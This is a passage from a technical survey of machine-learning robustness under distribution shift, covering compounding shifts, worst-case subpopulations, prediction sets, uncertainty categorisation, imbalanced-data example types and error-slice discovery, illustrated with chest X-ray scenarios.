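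Real attributes are seldom independent. A hospital may use portable machines mostly for patients who can't stand, which makes the combination more common. Or it may X-ray all children in one room with a fixed machine, so the training set contains no such films. On a children's intensive-care ward, the combination could be routine.

A rare combination of attributes does not necessarily fall in a sparse region of representation space, because the feature extractor $g$ may discard some of those attributes. The model can also be right on a combination it has never seen if $g$ encodes the attributes in separate directions and their effects on the scores add up. Errors are more likely when one attribute changes the effect of another, for example if the portable machine blurs the fine detail that matters most in a small chest.

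### Measuring whether shifts compound

Two shifts compound if they do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy without any shift, $A_1$ and $A_2$ the accuracies under each shift alone, and $A_{12}$ the accuracy under both. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

$$I = (A_0 - A_{12}) - \bigl[(A_0 - A_1) + (A_0 - A_2)\bigr]$$

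A positive value means compounding, and a negative one means that the shifts partly overlap or offset each other.

Whether two shifts compound, meaning that they do more harm together than their separate effects predict, depends on the scale. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% under one shift and to 84% under the other. Adding the drops of 5 and 6 points gives a predicted accuracy of 79% under both. Another method is to add the changes in log-odds, which assumes that each shift multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as it does alone. The odds are 9 to 1 at 90%, 5.67 to 1 at 85% and 5.25 to 1 at 84%, so the predicted joint odds are $5.67 \times 5.25 / 9 = 3.31$ to 1, or an accuracy of 76.8%. An observed accuracy of 78% is below the first prediction and above the second, so the shifts compound on the accuracy scale but not on the log-odds scale.

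Neither accuracy nor log-odds is in general the right scale for judging whether shifts compound. Suppose a model classifies an input correctly when the input's margin is positive, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. Margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Each shift lowers every margin by 1, and both together lower it by exactly 2. Accuracy is 97.7% without a shift, 84.1% with either one and 50% with both. Adding the two drops in accuracy predicts 70.5%, so the shifts seem to compound by about 20 points. Adding the drops in log-odds predicts 39.6%, so the shifts seem to do less damage together than expected.

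This example also explains why an accurate model can tolerate one mild shift but fail under two. The first shift uses up most of the margin. If one shift has already reduced a two-class model to guessing, however, a second can hardly lower its accuracy further.

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each is calculated from four accuracies, and each accuracy has its own sampling error. With 1,000 separate test images per condition, the 95% margin of error for the interaction in the 78% example is about 4.5 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 20,000 images per condition.

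There is a theoretical case in which shifts don't compound. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, consider predictions that go out of date, such as how well an asylum seeker will do in a given place. They model each period's change as a random disturbance of the relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome. If a model is two periods old and the disturbances have strengths $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, its mean squared error relative to the best current prediction is

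$$(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2)\,\sigma^2 + O(\kappa_1 \kappa_2),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in outcomes that the characteristics leave unexplained. With both strengths at 0.05, the leading term is $0.1\sigma^2$, while the remainder is of the order of $\kappa_1\kappa_2 = 0.0025$. The errors of small shifts therefore nearly add up.

This works because Bansak and colleagues assume that each disturbance averages zero, whatever the previous one was. If the two shifts instead each raise the true outcome by one unit, the prediction is off by two units, and the squared error is 4 instead of $1 + 1 = 2$. Even small shifts can therefore produce more squared error together than the sum of their separate squared errors when they push the prediction error in the same direction.

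### A benchmark of combined shifts

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on combined shifts, reported in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained and tested over 100,000 models, using 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data.

They built 165 of the pairs from five image datasets with recorded attributes. In dSprites, for example, a model has to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and the images also vary in object colour, background colour and size. Jeon and colleagues changed the training data in one of three ways:

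- *Spurious correlation.* Nearly every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, with 1% counterexamples.
- *Low-data drift.* Red objects are much rarer than yellow and blue ones.
- *Unseen data shift.* No training image shows a blue object.

The study combines shifts by applying each one to a different attribute. For example, a training set might link colour to shape and also leave out one of the backgrounds. With three attributes, there are nine ways to apply a single shift and 24 ways to apply two or three, which gives 33 pairs of training and test sets per dataset. In the test sets, every combination of attributes is equally common. The other three pairs come from real datasets with natural shifts: animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years, and tissue slides from new hospitals.

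On average, accuracy fell as the number of simultaneous shifts grew. But most of the drop came from spurious correlation, which alone lowered accuracy more than low-data drift and unseen data shift did together. Adding either of those two shifts to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further.

Accuracy can only fall so far, which may explain part of this result. A model that judges shape purely by colour gets a third of the dSprites test images right, because each colour is equally common for every shape. It already ignores shape, so a new background can do little extra harm. Jeon and colleagues find that combined shifts are worse than single ones, but they compare average accuracies and do not calculate interactions. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops.

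The table gives the average accuracy of each family of methods over all shifts, single and combined. Pretrained networks had first learned from ImageNet.

| Approach | Constructed shifts, from scratch | Constructed shifts, pretrained | Real datasets, from scratch | Real datasets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (altered copies of images) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
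| Simulating unfamiliar image styles | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Removing misleading cues | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Prioritising the worst group | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Penalising unstable features | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

Pretraining raised the average of every method. Augmentation was the best of these families on the constructed shifts, but on the real datasets it helped only when combined with pretraining, and then it beat simulated styles by only half a point. Specialised methods helped little with the shifts they were designed for. For example, GroupDRO with pretraining scored 81.2% on the constructed shifts, compared with 81.5% for the plain network. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others.

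Jeon and colleagues also tested six vision-language models, which classify an image from a written prompt, without training them on the task. The models averaged 82.3% on the constructed shifts but only 32.2% on the real datasets. Unfamiliar tasks probably explain most of this gap. After further training, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 16.3% to 72.7% on the satellite images and from 51.1% to 95.3% on the tissue slides. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

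The comparison between single and combined shifts relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, because only they had enough images to keep the training sets equally large. Even so, these sets have only about 1,090 images for dSprites and 227 for CelebA, so the 1% that are counterexamples to a spurious correlation amount to 11 images in dSprites and two in CelebA. With so few counterexamples, it's not surprising that spurious correlation dominated.

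The uniform test sets also give rare combinations far more weight than they would have in most hospitals. The benchmark never applies the same kind of shift to two attributes. For example, it doesn't test a model on a six-year-old patient when both the age and the make of scanner are new to the model.

### City streets at night

Driving simulators let researchers change several conditions separately and together. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five: countryside or city, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Each model drove 100 runs per condition, each under seven seconds long.

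One driving model was tested on every combination of three changes with the same training data, so its results can be compared directly. It was trained on rural roads on dry summer days, with cars present, using image features from the pretrained model BLIP-2. It had a 100% success rate under those conditions.

| Change from training conditions | Success rate | Prediction from adding single drops | Interaction |
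|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60.6% | | |
| Night | 92.1% | | |
| Animals | 97.3% | | |
| City and night | 84.8% | 52.7% | −32.1 points |
| City and animals | 63.6% | 57.9% | −5.7 points |
| Night and animals | 86.2% | 89.4% | +3.2 points |
| City, night and animals | 86.0% | 50.0% | −36.0 points |

Only night and animals compounded, and with 100 runs per condition, 3.2 points could easily be chance. Driving in the city was much easier at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges visible again. Another possible reason is that the simulator builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, so the night-time scenes may show different and easier streets.

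Averages over several models look similar for this pair. Success fell by 31.2 points in the city, 31.0 at night and 28.6 in the city at night. Other combinations were far worse. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81.0 points, which Mallak and Maalouf describe as strong compounding.

That comparison is less reliable. A drop from spring to summer can only be measured on a model trained on spring scenes, while the 31-point average for night also includes models trained on summer scenes. The spring-trained model was weaker, with an average success rate of 45.4% in new conditions, compared with 52.4% for a summer-trained model with the same design and amount of training data. Some of the apparent compounding may therefore be due to differences between the models.

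The number of changes is also a poor guide to difficulty. For a small transformer trained without pretrained features, average success fell from 100% to 63%, 56% and 49% as the number of changes rose from zero to three. With BLIP-2 features, it was 89.0% with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three. The sets of conditions differ at each step, so an average can rise because it no longer includes dry daytime city driving, where the BLIP-2 model did worst. The pretrained features helped a great deal, consistent with the results of Jeon and colleagues, but BLIP-2 took over two seconds per decision, far too slow for a moving car.

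### Satellite images of Africa in later years

Strong compounding does occur outside simulators. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of natural distribution shifts, includes a task in which a model assigns satellite images to 62 categories of building and land use. The training images date from 2002–2013 and cover all five regions of the world. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on new locations:

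| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 points |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 points |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 points |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 points |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 points |

In the earlier period, Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy, so an audit by region would have given no warning. In the later years, accuracy in the other four regions fell by an average of only 5.7 points. If Africa had lost as much, its accuracy would have been 63.4%. Its actual accuracy was 31.1 points lower, and this difference is the interaction between region and time.

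The choice of scale matters little here. In the other regions, the odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 1.3. The same factor would have left accuracy in Africa at 63.8%, which is almost what adding the drops predicts. The odds in Africa actually fell by a factor of 4.7.

It is less clear why this happened. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where accuracy remained the highest of any region. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania may look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. Africa also has a different mix of categories, with far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly at that point.

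In a further experiment, half of the training images came from 2013–2018, with the total number unchanged. Accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region and from 53.0% to 57.4% on average. Missing recent data therefore accounts for a good part of the failure. The rest could come from harder images, a different mix of categories, or too few recent African examples even in the mixed training set. GroupDRO with years as the groups did not help, scoring 30.8% in the worst region.

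The satellite and driving results differ on whether shifts compound. Accuracy can collapse under a combination of shifts that are harmless separately, but one shift can also cancel much of the damage from another. Testing each shift separately is therefore not enough to predict their combined effect. Jeon and colleagues provide good evidence that more shifts usually mean lower accuracy. There is no comparable evidence for the stronger claim that the joint drop usually exceeds the sum of the single drops, and even effects that simply add up can look like compounding on the accuracy scale.

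### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An auditor can't list every combination of attributes in advance, and most would contain too few examples to test. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead ask how badly a model performs on the worst-performing subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data.

The auditor chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as location, year and cloud cover. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's expected loss on inputs with those attributes. The worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$ consists of the inputs with the highest $\mu(Z)$, so its average loss is the average over the upper tail:

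$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest.

Suppose two independent attributes each occur in 10% of the data. The expected loss is 1.0 with neither, 1.2 with either one and 4.0 with both. The average loss is only 1.07, so it barely reflects the high loss on the combination. For $\alpha = 1\%$, the worst subpopulation is exactly the inputs with both attributes, and $W_\alpha = 4.0$. For $\alpha = 10\%$, it also includes inputs with only one attribute, and $W_\alpha = 1.2 + (0.01 \times 2.8)/0.1 = 1.48$. The method finds the combination without anyone specifying it, but a large $\alpha$ mostly hides its high loss by averaging in other inputs.

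In practice, an auditor sees the loss on each example but not $\mu(Z)$. Simply averaging the highest individual losses would pick out mislabelled and unlucky examples. Li and colleagues therefore estimate $W_\alpha$ in two stages:

1. On one part of the data, train a second model to predict the loss from $Z$.
2. On the other part, compute the tail average of the predicted losses. Then add a correction, the average gap between actual and predicted loss among the examples in the predicted tail.

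They swap the parts and average the results, so every example contributes to the final estimate. Without the correction, errors in the loss predictions would carry over directly into the estimate.

Li and colleagues used the satellite data to test whether this helps in choosing a model. Four models had accuracies between 59% and 61% on images from 2002–2013. A DenseNet trained with a penalty on unstable features had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss on the same images. The CLIP model's lead grew as $\alpha$ got smaller.

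The CLIP-based model did perform best on the later images. Its accuracy was 56% overall and 38% in Africa, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the other three models. The difference in loss was larger. On the African images, its average loss was 3.08, while the other three had losses between 4.46 and 5.61. Assigning equal probability to all 62 categories would give a loss of $\ln 62 \approx 4.13$, so those three models were often wrong and badly overconfident.

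However, the method didn't predict that Africa would be the problem. It can only examine subpopulations in the data it has, and those data contained no images of Africa from later years. It identified a model that was less fragile in general, and that model's performance also dropped less on the new combination. This is a single success with four models, and CLIP's broader training data, 400 million images and captions, may explain both results.

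### Setting thresholds without new labels

Ideally, a model that outputs sets of possible diagnoses would include the true one for, say, 90% of patients with each disease, even rare ones. When conditions change, a hospital usually has many new films but no new labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, without further assumptions about the shift, no method can guarantee this coverage from such data while keeping the sets as small as possible.

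The model gives each film $x$ and class $c$ a score $s(x, c)$, which is lower when the class fits better. The output set contains every class whose score is below that class's threshold:

$$C(x) = \{c : s(x, c) \le q_c\}$$

For 90% coverage of pneumonia, the threshold must be high enough to include 90% of true pneumonia cases. The threshold therefore depends on the scores of pneumonia cases at the new hospital, and without labels we don't know which films those are.

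The proof compares two hospitals with the same films. Suppose 10% of the films show typical pneumonia, and another 10% look unusual and have high pneumonia scores. None of the unusual films are pneumonia at hospital P, but all of them are at hospital Q, where they make up half of the pneumonia cases. A method without labels has the same input from both hospitals, so it must treat them the same way.

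To reach 90% coverage at hospital Q, the method has to include pneumonia for at least 80% of the unusual films, even if it covers every typical case, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. At hospital P, these inclusions add pneumonia to the output for 8% of all patients without improving coverage. More unlabelled films would not help, because the two hospitals' films would still look the same.

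The result does not apply if the hospital knows enough about how the data changed. Under covariate shift alone, a given film is still as likely to show pneumonia as before, so the hospital can reweight the old labelled films to match the new ones, provided the old films cover the same kinds of film. Under label shift alone, pneumonia cases look the same as before and only their frequency changes, so the old class thresholds remain valid. If the inputs and the class frequencies change together, both assumptions may fail.

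The proof allows any change in the relation between films and diagnoses, and such a change can make the method fail even if the films stay the same. This problem is different from shifts compounding each other. Two mild shifts that follow a known pattern may still be manageable.

Han and colleagues also measured coverage under real shifts, with a target of 90%. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, both set on the old data:

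| Shift | Average coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted photographs, 100 classes | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Human actions, new dataset and sensor, 5 classes | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

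Separate thresholds helped the worst class in the first three cases but made the sets larger. For the sketches, they also lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. With the new sensor, they made almost no difference. Han and colleagues consider the sensor case a plausible example of several things changing at once, but we can't confirm from coverage failures which parts of the distribution changed.

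New labels solve the problem, but a hospital needs a fair number of them. To guarantee 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' method requires at least 74 labelled examples per class with 60 classes, or 42 with two. If 5% of a hospital's films are abnormal, finding 42 abnormal ones means labelling about 840 films. If a class has fewer examples than the minimum, the method includes that class in every prediction set, which is safe but uninformative. Even at the minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so the sets can be much larger than necessary. Halving the error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels.

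## Telling the kinds of failure region apart

A hospital that can pay for only a few hundred new labels has to decide which films to label and whether more labels would help. More side-lying films would help with the side-lying patient, while the faint shadow needs second readings or a better view of the chest. If the model keeps missing untreated pneumothoraces even though the training set contains plenty of them, the hospital may need a new output layer or a different model.

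The model's confidence isn't enough to determine which remedy fits. As *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, a prediction near 50% can mean that both classes are equally likely or that there is too little training data to decide. The paper uses an evidential classifier, which outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, so its output can show whether a 50% prediction is based on a lot of evidence or hardly any.

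*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead splits epistemic uncertainty by class. In its example of a condition graded by severity, two errors on grade 3 cases had nearly the same total uncertainty, 0.024 and 0.027. In the error where the model answered grade 0, the uncertainty was mostly about grade 2. In the one where it answered grade 2, uncertainty about grade 0 was raised. The split identifies the classes involved but doesn't explain why the model was wrong.

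### Three scores for an uncertain prediction

Sun and colleagues look for the reason by comparing an uncertain input with labelled examples. Their scheme, DAUC (density-based approach for uncertainty categorization), sorts predictions that some other method has already flagged as uncertain:

1. *Outlier score.* Take the inverse of the training vectors' kernel density $p(x)$ at the new input $x$: $T_{\text{OOD}}(x) = 1/p(x)$. The input is an outlier if its density is lower than that of every training example.
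2. *Confusion density matrix.* Group the validation examples by true class $c_1$ and predicted class $c_2$. For each group $\mathcal{C}_{c_1 \to c_2}$, compute a separate density at $x$ by averaging the values of the kernel $\kappa$:
$$P_{c_1,c_2}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_{c_1 \to c_2}|} \sum_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{C}_{c_1 \to c_2}} \kappa\bigl(g(x), g(\tilde x)\bigr)$$
3. *Boundary score.* If $\hat c$ is the predicted class, add up the densities of examples that the model correctly assigned to other classes: $T_{\text{Bnd}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,c}(x)$.
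4. *Misclassification score.* Add up the densities of examples that the model wrongly assigned to $\hat c$: $T_{\text{IDM}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} P_{c,\hat c}(x)$. (IDM stands for in-distribution misclassification.)

An input can exceed both the boundary and the misclassification threshold. A flagged input that exceeds no threshold goes into a category called "other".

Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the last two thresholds so that the share of inputs above each one matches the model's error rate on validation data. In their main experiments, each threshold marked off the top 20% of test scores. Such a rule labels some inputs as boundary cases in every test set, even one whose classes lie far apart.

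The recommended fix differs by category. Outliers need new labelled data from their part of the input space. Near a boundary, small changes to the model can change its answer, so fine-tuning may be enough. Inputs that exceed only the misclassification threshold are harder to handle and may need a different representation or training set.

### A worked example

Suppose each film's vector is a single number, and the model classifies films below 0 as normal and films above 0 as abnormal. The training films lie at −4, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4. On the validation set, the model correctly classified abnormal films at 1 and 2 but misclassified one at −1 as normal. A new film lies at −0.5, so the model classifies it as normal. The kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two films.

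- The kernel values for the six training films add up to 1.58, so the density is 1.58/6 = 0.263 and $T_{\text{OOD}} = 3.80$. The most isolated training films, at −4 and 4, have a density of 0.191, which puts the threshold at 1/0.191 = 5.23. The new film is not an outlier.
- The recognised abnormal films are 1.5 and 2.5 units away, so $T_{\text{Bnd}} = (0.325 + 0.044)/2 = 0.18$.
- The missed abnormal film is half a unit away, so $T_{\text{IDM}} = 0.88$.

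With thresholds of, say, 0.3 for both scores, the film falls only into the misclassification category, which suggests that it is another missed abnormal film.

The outlier threshold is stricter than it looks, because each training film counts as its own neighbour, with the maximum kernel value of 1. If the training set contains one completely isolated film, a new film needs a kernel sum below 1 to count as an outlier. Two training films one unit away from it already give a sum of 1.21. A side-lying film with a few dozen similar films in the training set would therefore probably not count as an outlier, even though it lies in a sparse region.

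### Tests on moons, digits and photographs

Sun and colleagues first tested DAUC on two-dimensional data. They took Two-Moons, a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents, and added a small cluster to each class on the wrong side of the other crescent. They also added 1,500 outliers to the test set. A straight line can't separate these classes, so a linear model misclassified both clusters, some points near the line and the outliers. In their plots, DAUC assigned the outliers, the boundary points and the two clusters to the expected categories. Moving the line slightly would correct some of the boundary points but not the clusters.

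Dirty-MNIST allows a numerical test. It combines ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that blend two digits, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, and Sun and colleagues used pictures of clothing as outliers. They also built a similar set from CIFAR-10 photographs, with digits as the outliers. These are the F1 scores:

| Category | Dirty-MNIST | Dirty-CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1.000 | 0.972 |
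| Boundary | 0.961 | 0.887 |
| Misclassification | 0.924 | 0.705 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they seem. Clothing images look nothing like digits, and two standard outlier detectors also found almost all of them. Ordinary digits made up only about 15% of the Dirty-MNIST test set and clothing another 9%, so labeling everything except the clothing a boundary case would score about 0.91.

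For the misclassification category, Sun and colleagues used a Dirty-MNIST test set in which half the predictions were wrong. Flagging every example there gives an F1 score of 0.67. If they balanced the photographs in the same way, the score of 0.705 is only slightly better than flagging everything. Having so many errors in the test set also raises precision. On Dirty-MNIST, DAUC found 93% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct predictions. If a model were wrong 5% of the time, only 37% of the predictions flagged at those rates would be errors.

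### What uncertainty methods flag

DAUC can also show what kinds of input an uncertainty method tends to flag. Sun and colleagues compared three methods on Dirty-MNIST:

- a deep ensemble, which trains several networks separately and measures how much they disagree,
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units switched off,
- a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over each weight.

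Almost all of the examples in the top 5% by ensemble uncertainty were outliers. Monte Carlo dropout, however, gave some of the clothing images its lowest uncertainty. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme inputs saturate the network, so its output stays the same whichever units dropout turns off. Dropout was also the worst method for finding outliers among the photographs. The Bayesian network ranked few of those outliers near the top, but most of them were in the more uncertain half of the data.

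This matters for DAUC because it only sorts what another method has flagged. If a hospital used Monte Carlo dropout to flag films, some of the strangest ones might never reach DAUC's outlier test. An untreated pneumothorax that the model classifies as normal with 98% confidence would not reach it either.

### Retraining for the flagged examples

If the categories reflect different causes, they should help in choosing a remedy. Sun and colleagues tried one remedy for the test examples with the lowest accuracy, those that were both boundary and misclassification cases. They ranked the training examples by their similarity to these test examples in representation space, discarded the least similar, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy on these test examples rose roughly in proportion to the share of training data discarded, until too little remained.

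The experiment used linear models on three small datasets and a ResNet-18 on Dirty-MNIST. A linear model is bound to benefit from concentrating on one neighbourhood, because a straight line fits a short stretch of a curved boundary better than the whole boundary. The same retraining also helped on examples in only one of the two categories, though less so for pure boundary cases, so the experiment doesn't test whether different categories need different remedies. The retraining also requires a batch of difficult test examples in advance and a new model for them.

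### When one mistake counts as much as 500

The confusion density matrix averages each group separately, which discards the group's size. Suppose that, half a unit from a new film, the model correctly classified 500 normal validation films and made its only mistake of calling an abnormal film normal. The density is 0.88 for both groups. The misclassification score uses only the density of the mistakes, so it is as high as if the model had missed 500 abnormal films there and got nothing right, even though its error rate there is 0.2%.

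Scores can be too low when a type of mistake is common. If the model missed 500 abnormal films and 20 of them form a tight cluster of untreated pneumothoraces, those 20 add at most 20/500, or 0.04, to the score of a new film in the cluster. If the validation set contains only one false alarm, a film near it can score close to 1, and the same threshold applies to both films.

Multiplying each density by its group size restores the counts. One can then estimate the local error rate among predictions of class $\hat c$:

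$$\hat e(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \neq \hat c} |\mathcal{C}_{c \to \hat c}|\, P_{c,\hat c}(x)}{\sum_{c} |\mathcal{C}_{c \to \hat c}|\, P_{c,\hat c}(x)}$$

In the first example this gives the correct value, 1/501. The correction also avoids undefined averages when there are many classes. With 100 classes there are 9,900 possible kinds of mistake, but a model with 80% accuracy makes only 2,000 mistakes on 10,000 validation images, so most groups are empty and have no average.

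A suitable kernel width also depends on the number of dimensions. Sun and colleagues scaled every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1, used a width of 1, and found that a representation with about ten dimensions worked well. If $d$ such coordinates are independent, the squared distance between two random vectors is about $2d$, so the kernel value is about $e^{-d}$. This is about 0.00005 in ten dimensions, but in 2,048 dimensions it is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

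### Where subgroups and combined shifts land

DAUC has no category for small subgroups or for concurrent shifts. The table shows where the four difficult films from the start would probably end up:

| Film | Likely category in DAUC |
|---|---|
| Side-lying patient | Outlier only if the region is nearly empty |
| Faint shadow | Boundary and misclassification |
| Untreated pneumothorax, called normal | Misclassification if the validation set has similar missed cases, otherwise "other" |
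| Child on a new scanner | Any, depending on where $g$ places the film |

The two clusters added to Two-Moons are in effect small subgroups. DAUC found them because the validation set contained examples of both; without those examples, DAUC would have had no record of the mistakes. A high misclassification score also doesn't show whether the neighbouring errors share a cause, such as a missing chest drain.

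For the child's film, the score measures only the result of the shifts. If age and scanner each move the vector towards the boundary, the film looks like an ordinary borderline case, and a second reading by a radiologist would do nothing to adapt the model to children. The film's vector can also fall in a dense region because of feature collapse, where the extractor gives unfamiliar inputs the same vectors as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023) gives this as a possible reason why density in representation space often works poorly.

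Where labels truly conflict, the validation set contains both correct and wrong predictions for each class, so both scores are high. Sun and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for such cases, but adjusting the decision boundary cannot bring the error rate below the Bayes error.

A film can belong to several of the four regions at once, and one can hide another. If radiologists are evenly split on a certain kind of film and only four such films are nearby, there is a one in eight chance that all four labels agree, which would conceal the split. Finding out whether the classes overlap in a sparse region may therefore require more films.

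### Safe, borderline, rare and outlier examples

Research on imbalanced data has an older scheme that needs no trained model. Napierala and Stefanowski (2015), in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers*, sort each example of the rarer class by the labels of its five nearest neighbours:

- *Safe:* four or five neighbours have the same label.
- *Borderline:* two or three do.
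- *Rare:* one does, and the pair is itself isolated among examples of the other class.
- *Outlier:* none does.

In 26 datasets, most of them from a standard public collection, they found that all four types usually occur together. Outliers made up more than half of the minority class in some datasets. The table gives the share of minority examples that PART, a method that learns if-then rules, classified correctly in four of the datasets:

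| Dataset | Safe | Borderline | Rare | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 91.7% | 69.5% | 17.1% | 8.8% |
| Credit risk | 65.7% | 53.3% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Abalone | 74.3% | 27.8% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| Yeast | 73.3% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |

PART doesn't classify by nearest neighbours, so this drop isn't built into the definitions.

The type of example also gave some guidance on which remedy to use. The NCR method deletes majority examples that conflict with their neighbours, and SMOTE adds artificial minority examples between real ones. On borderline credit cases, NCR raised accuracy from 53.3% to 76.9%, while SMOTE raised it only to 58.8%. On outliers in the yeast data, NCR raised it from 2.0% to 9.0%, while SMOTE raised it to 26.0%. The pattern is not dependable, because differences between the methods on borderline examples were not significant overall, and NCR did better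 on outliers in a heart disease dataset.

*Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Bellinger and colleagues, 2022) applied similar rules to all classes in the last layer of image classifiers. On three of five datasets, the networks were most accurate on safe training examples, and accuracy generally declined towards the outliers. In the smallest classes of the other two datasets, the networks were sometimes more accurate on borderline examples than on safe ones, perhaps because they had memorised the borderline examples individually.

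The neighbour rules need the true label, so they can sort training data but not a new patient's film. They also ignore distance. An abnormal film counts as safe if its five nearest neighbours are abnormal, even if all five are far away. When Napierala and Stefanowski instead counted only neighbours within a fixed radius, nearly 40% of the examples in one dataset had no neighbours and stayed unsorted. A subgroup with its own tight cluster also counts as safe, whether or not the model classifies it correctly. *Discovering Minority Sub-clusters and Local Difficulty Factors from Imbalanced Data* presents ImGrid, a clustering algorithm meant to find such subgroups together with overlap, rare cases and outliers. ImGrid recovered the simulated clusters in artificial data.

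An outlier may be a labelling mistake or a valid example of something rare, so Napierala and Stefanowski advise against deleting minority outliers. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes atypical examples, which come from parts of the input space where the data source rarely produces examples, from out-of-distribution examples, which come from parts where it never does. The paper recommends collecting more atypical examples and considering out-of-distribution ones for removal. It isn't always possible to tell the two apart from a dataset, because a kind of film that occurs once in a million has a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 training films.

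### Small disjuncts

Decision trees and rule learners divide the input space into explicit regions, so the errors in each region are easy to count. A disjunct is one rule, or one leaf of a tree, and its size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss measured how errors are spread across disjuncts in 30 datasets.

On a dataset of 435 voting records, an unpruned decision tree had an error rate of 6.9%. Disjuncts of size 0 to 4 contained 73% of the errors but only 5.1% of the correct predictions. The error rate was therefore about 51% in these small disjuncts and 2% in the rest of the tree. Pruning, which merges small leaves, lowered the total error rate to 5.3% but left the errors concentrated in the smaller disjuncts.

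Errors were less concentrated on some datasets. Weiss's measure is 1 if all errors come from the smallest disjuncts and 0 if they are spread evenly. For decision trees, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.87 and averaged 0.47. It was above 0.5 on every dataset with an error rate below 12%, and close to zero on the dataset with the highest error rate, 46%. Finding a model's small regions helps little when the model does badly almost everywhere.

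A small disjunct can represent a real subgroup, but it can also be a leaf that a tree grew around a wrong label, and its size doesn't show which. In experiments with artificial data, *Overlapping, rare examples and class decomposition in learning classifiers from imbalanced data* found that splitting the minority class into small parts did more damage than the low number of minority examples itself. Weiss and Hirsh, in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, added noise to two datasets and found that small disjuncts then contributed a disproportionate share of the errors.

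## Searching a representation space for clusters of errors

A neural network, unlike a decision tree, doesn't divide its inputs into explicit regions where an auditor could count the errors. If its errors on chest X-rays cluster around a kind of film that the records don't label, the auditor has to search for the cluster. The auditor is looking for an error slice, a set of examples that share some property and on which the model does much worse than average.

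### What counts as finding a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task as follows. The input is a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples without subgroup marks. The output is a list of rules $\psi$, each of which selects some of the examples. For a true slice $S$, such as untreated pneumothoraces, the search succeeds if at least one rule satisfies

$$P(x \in S \mid \psi(x) = 1) > \beta,$$

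so that more than a share $\beta$ of the selected examples belong to $S$.

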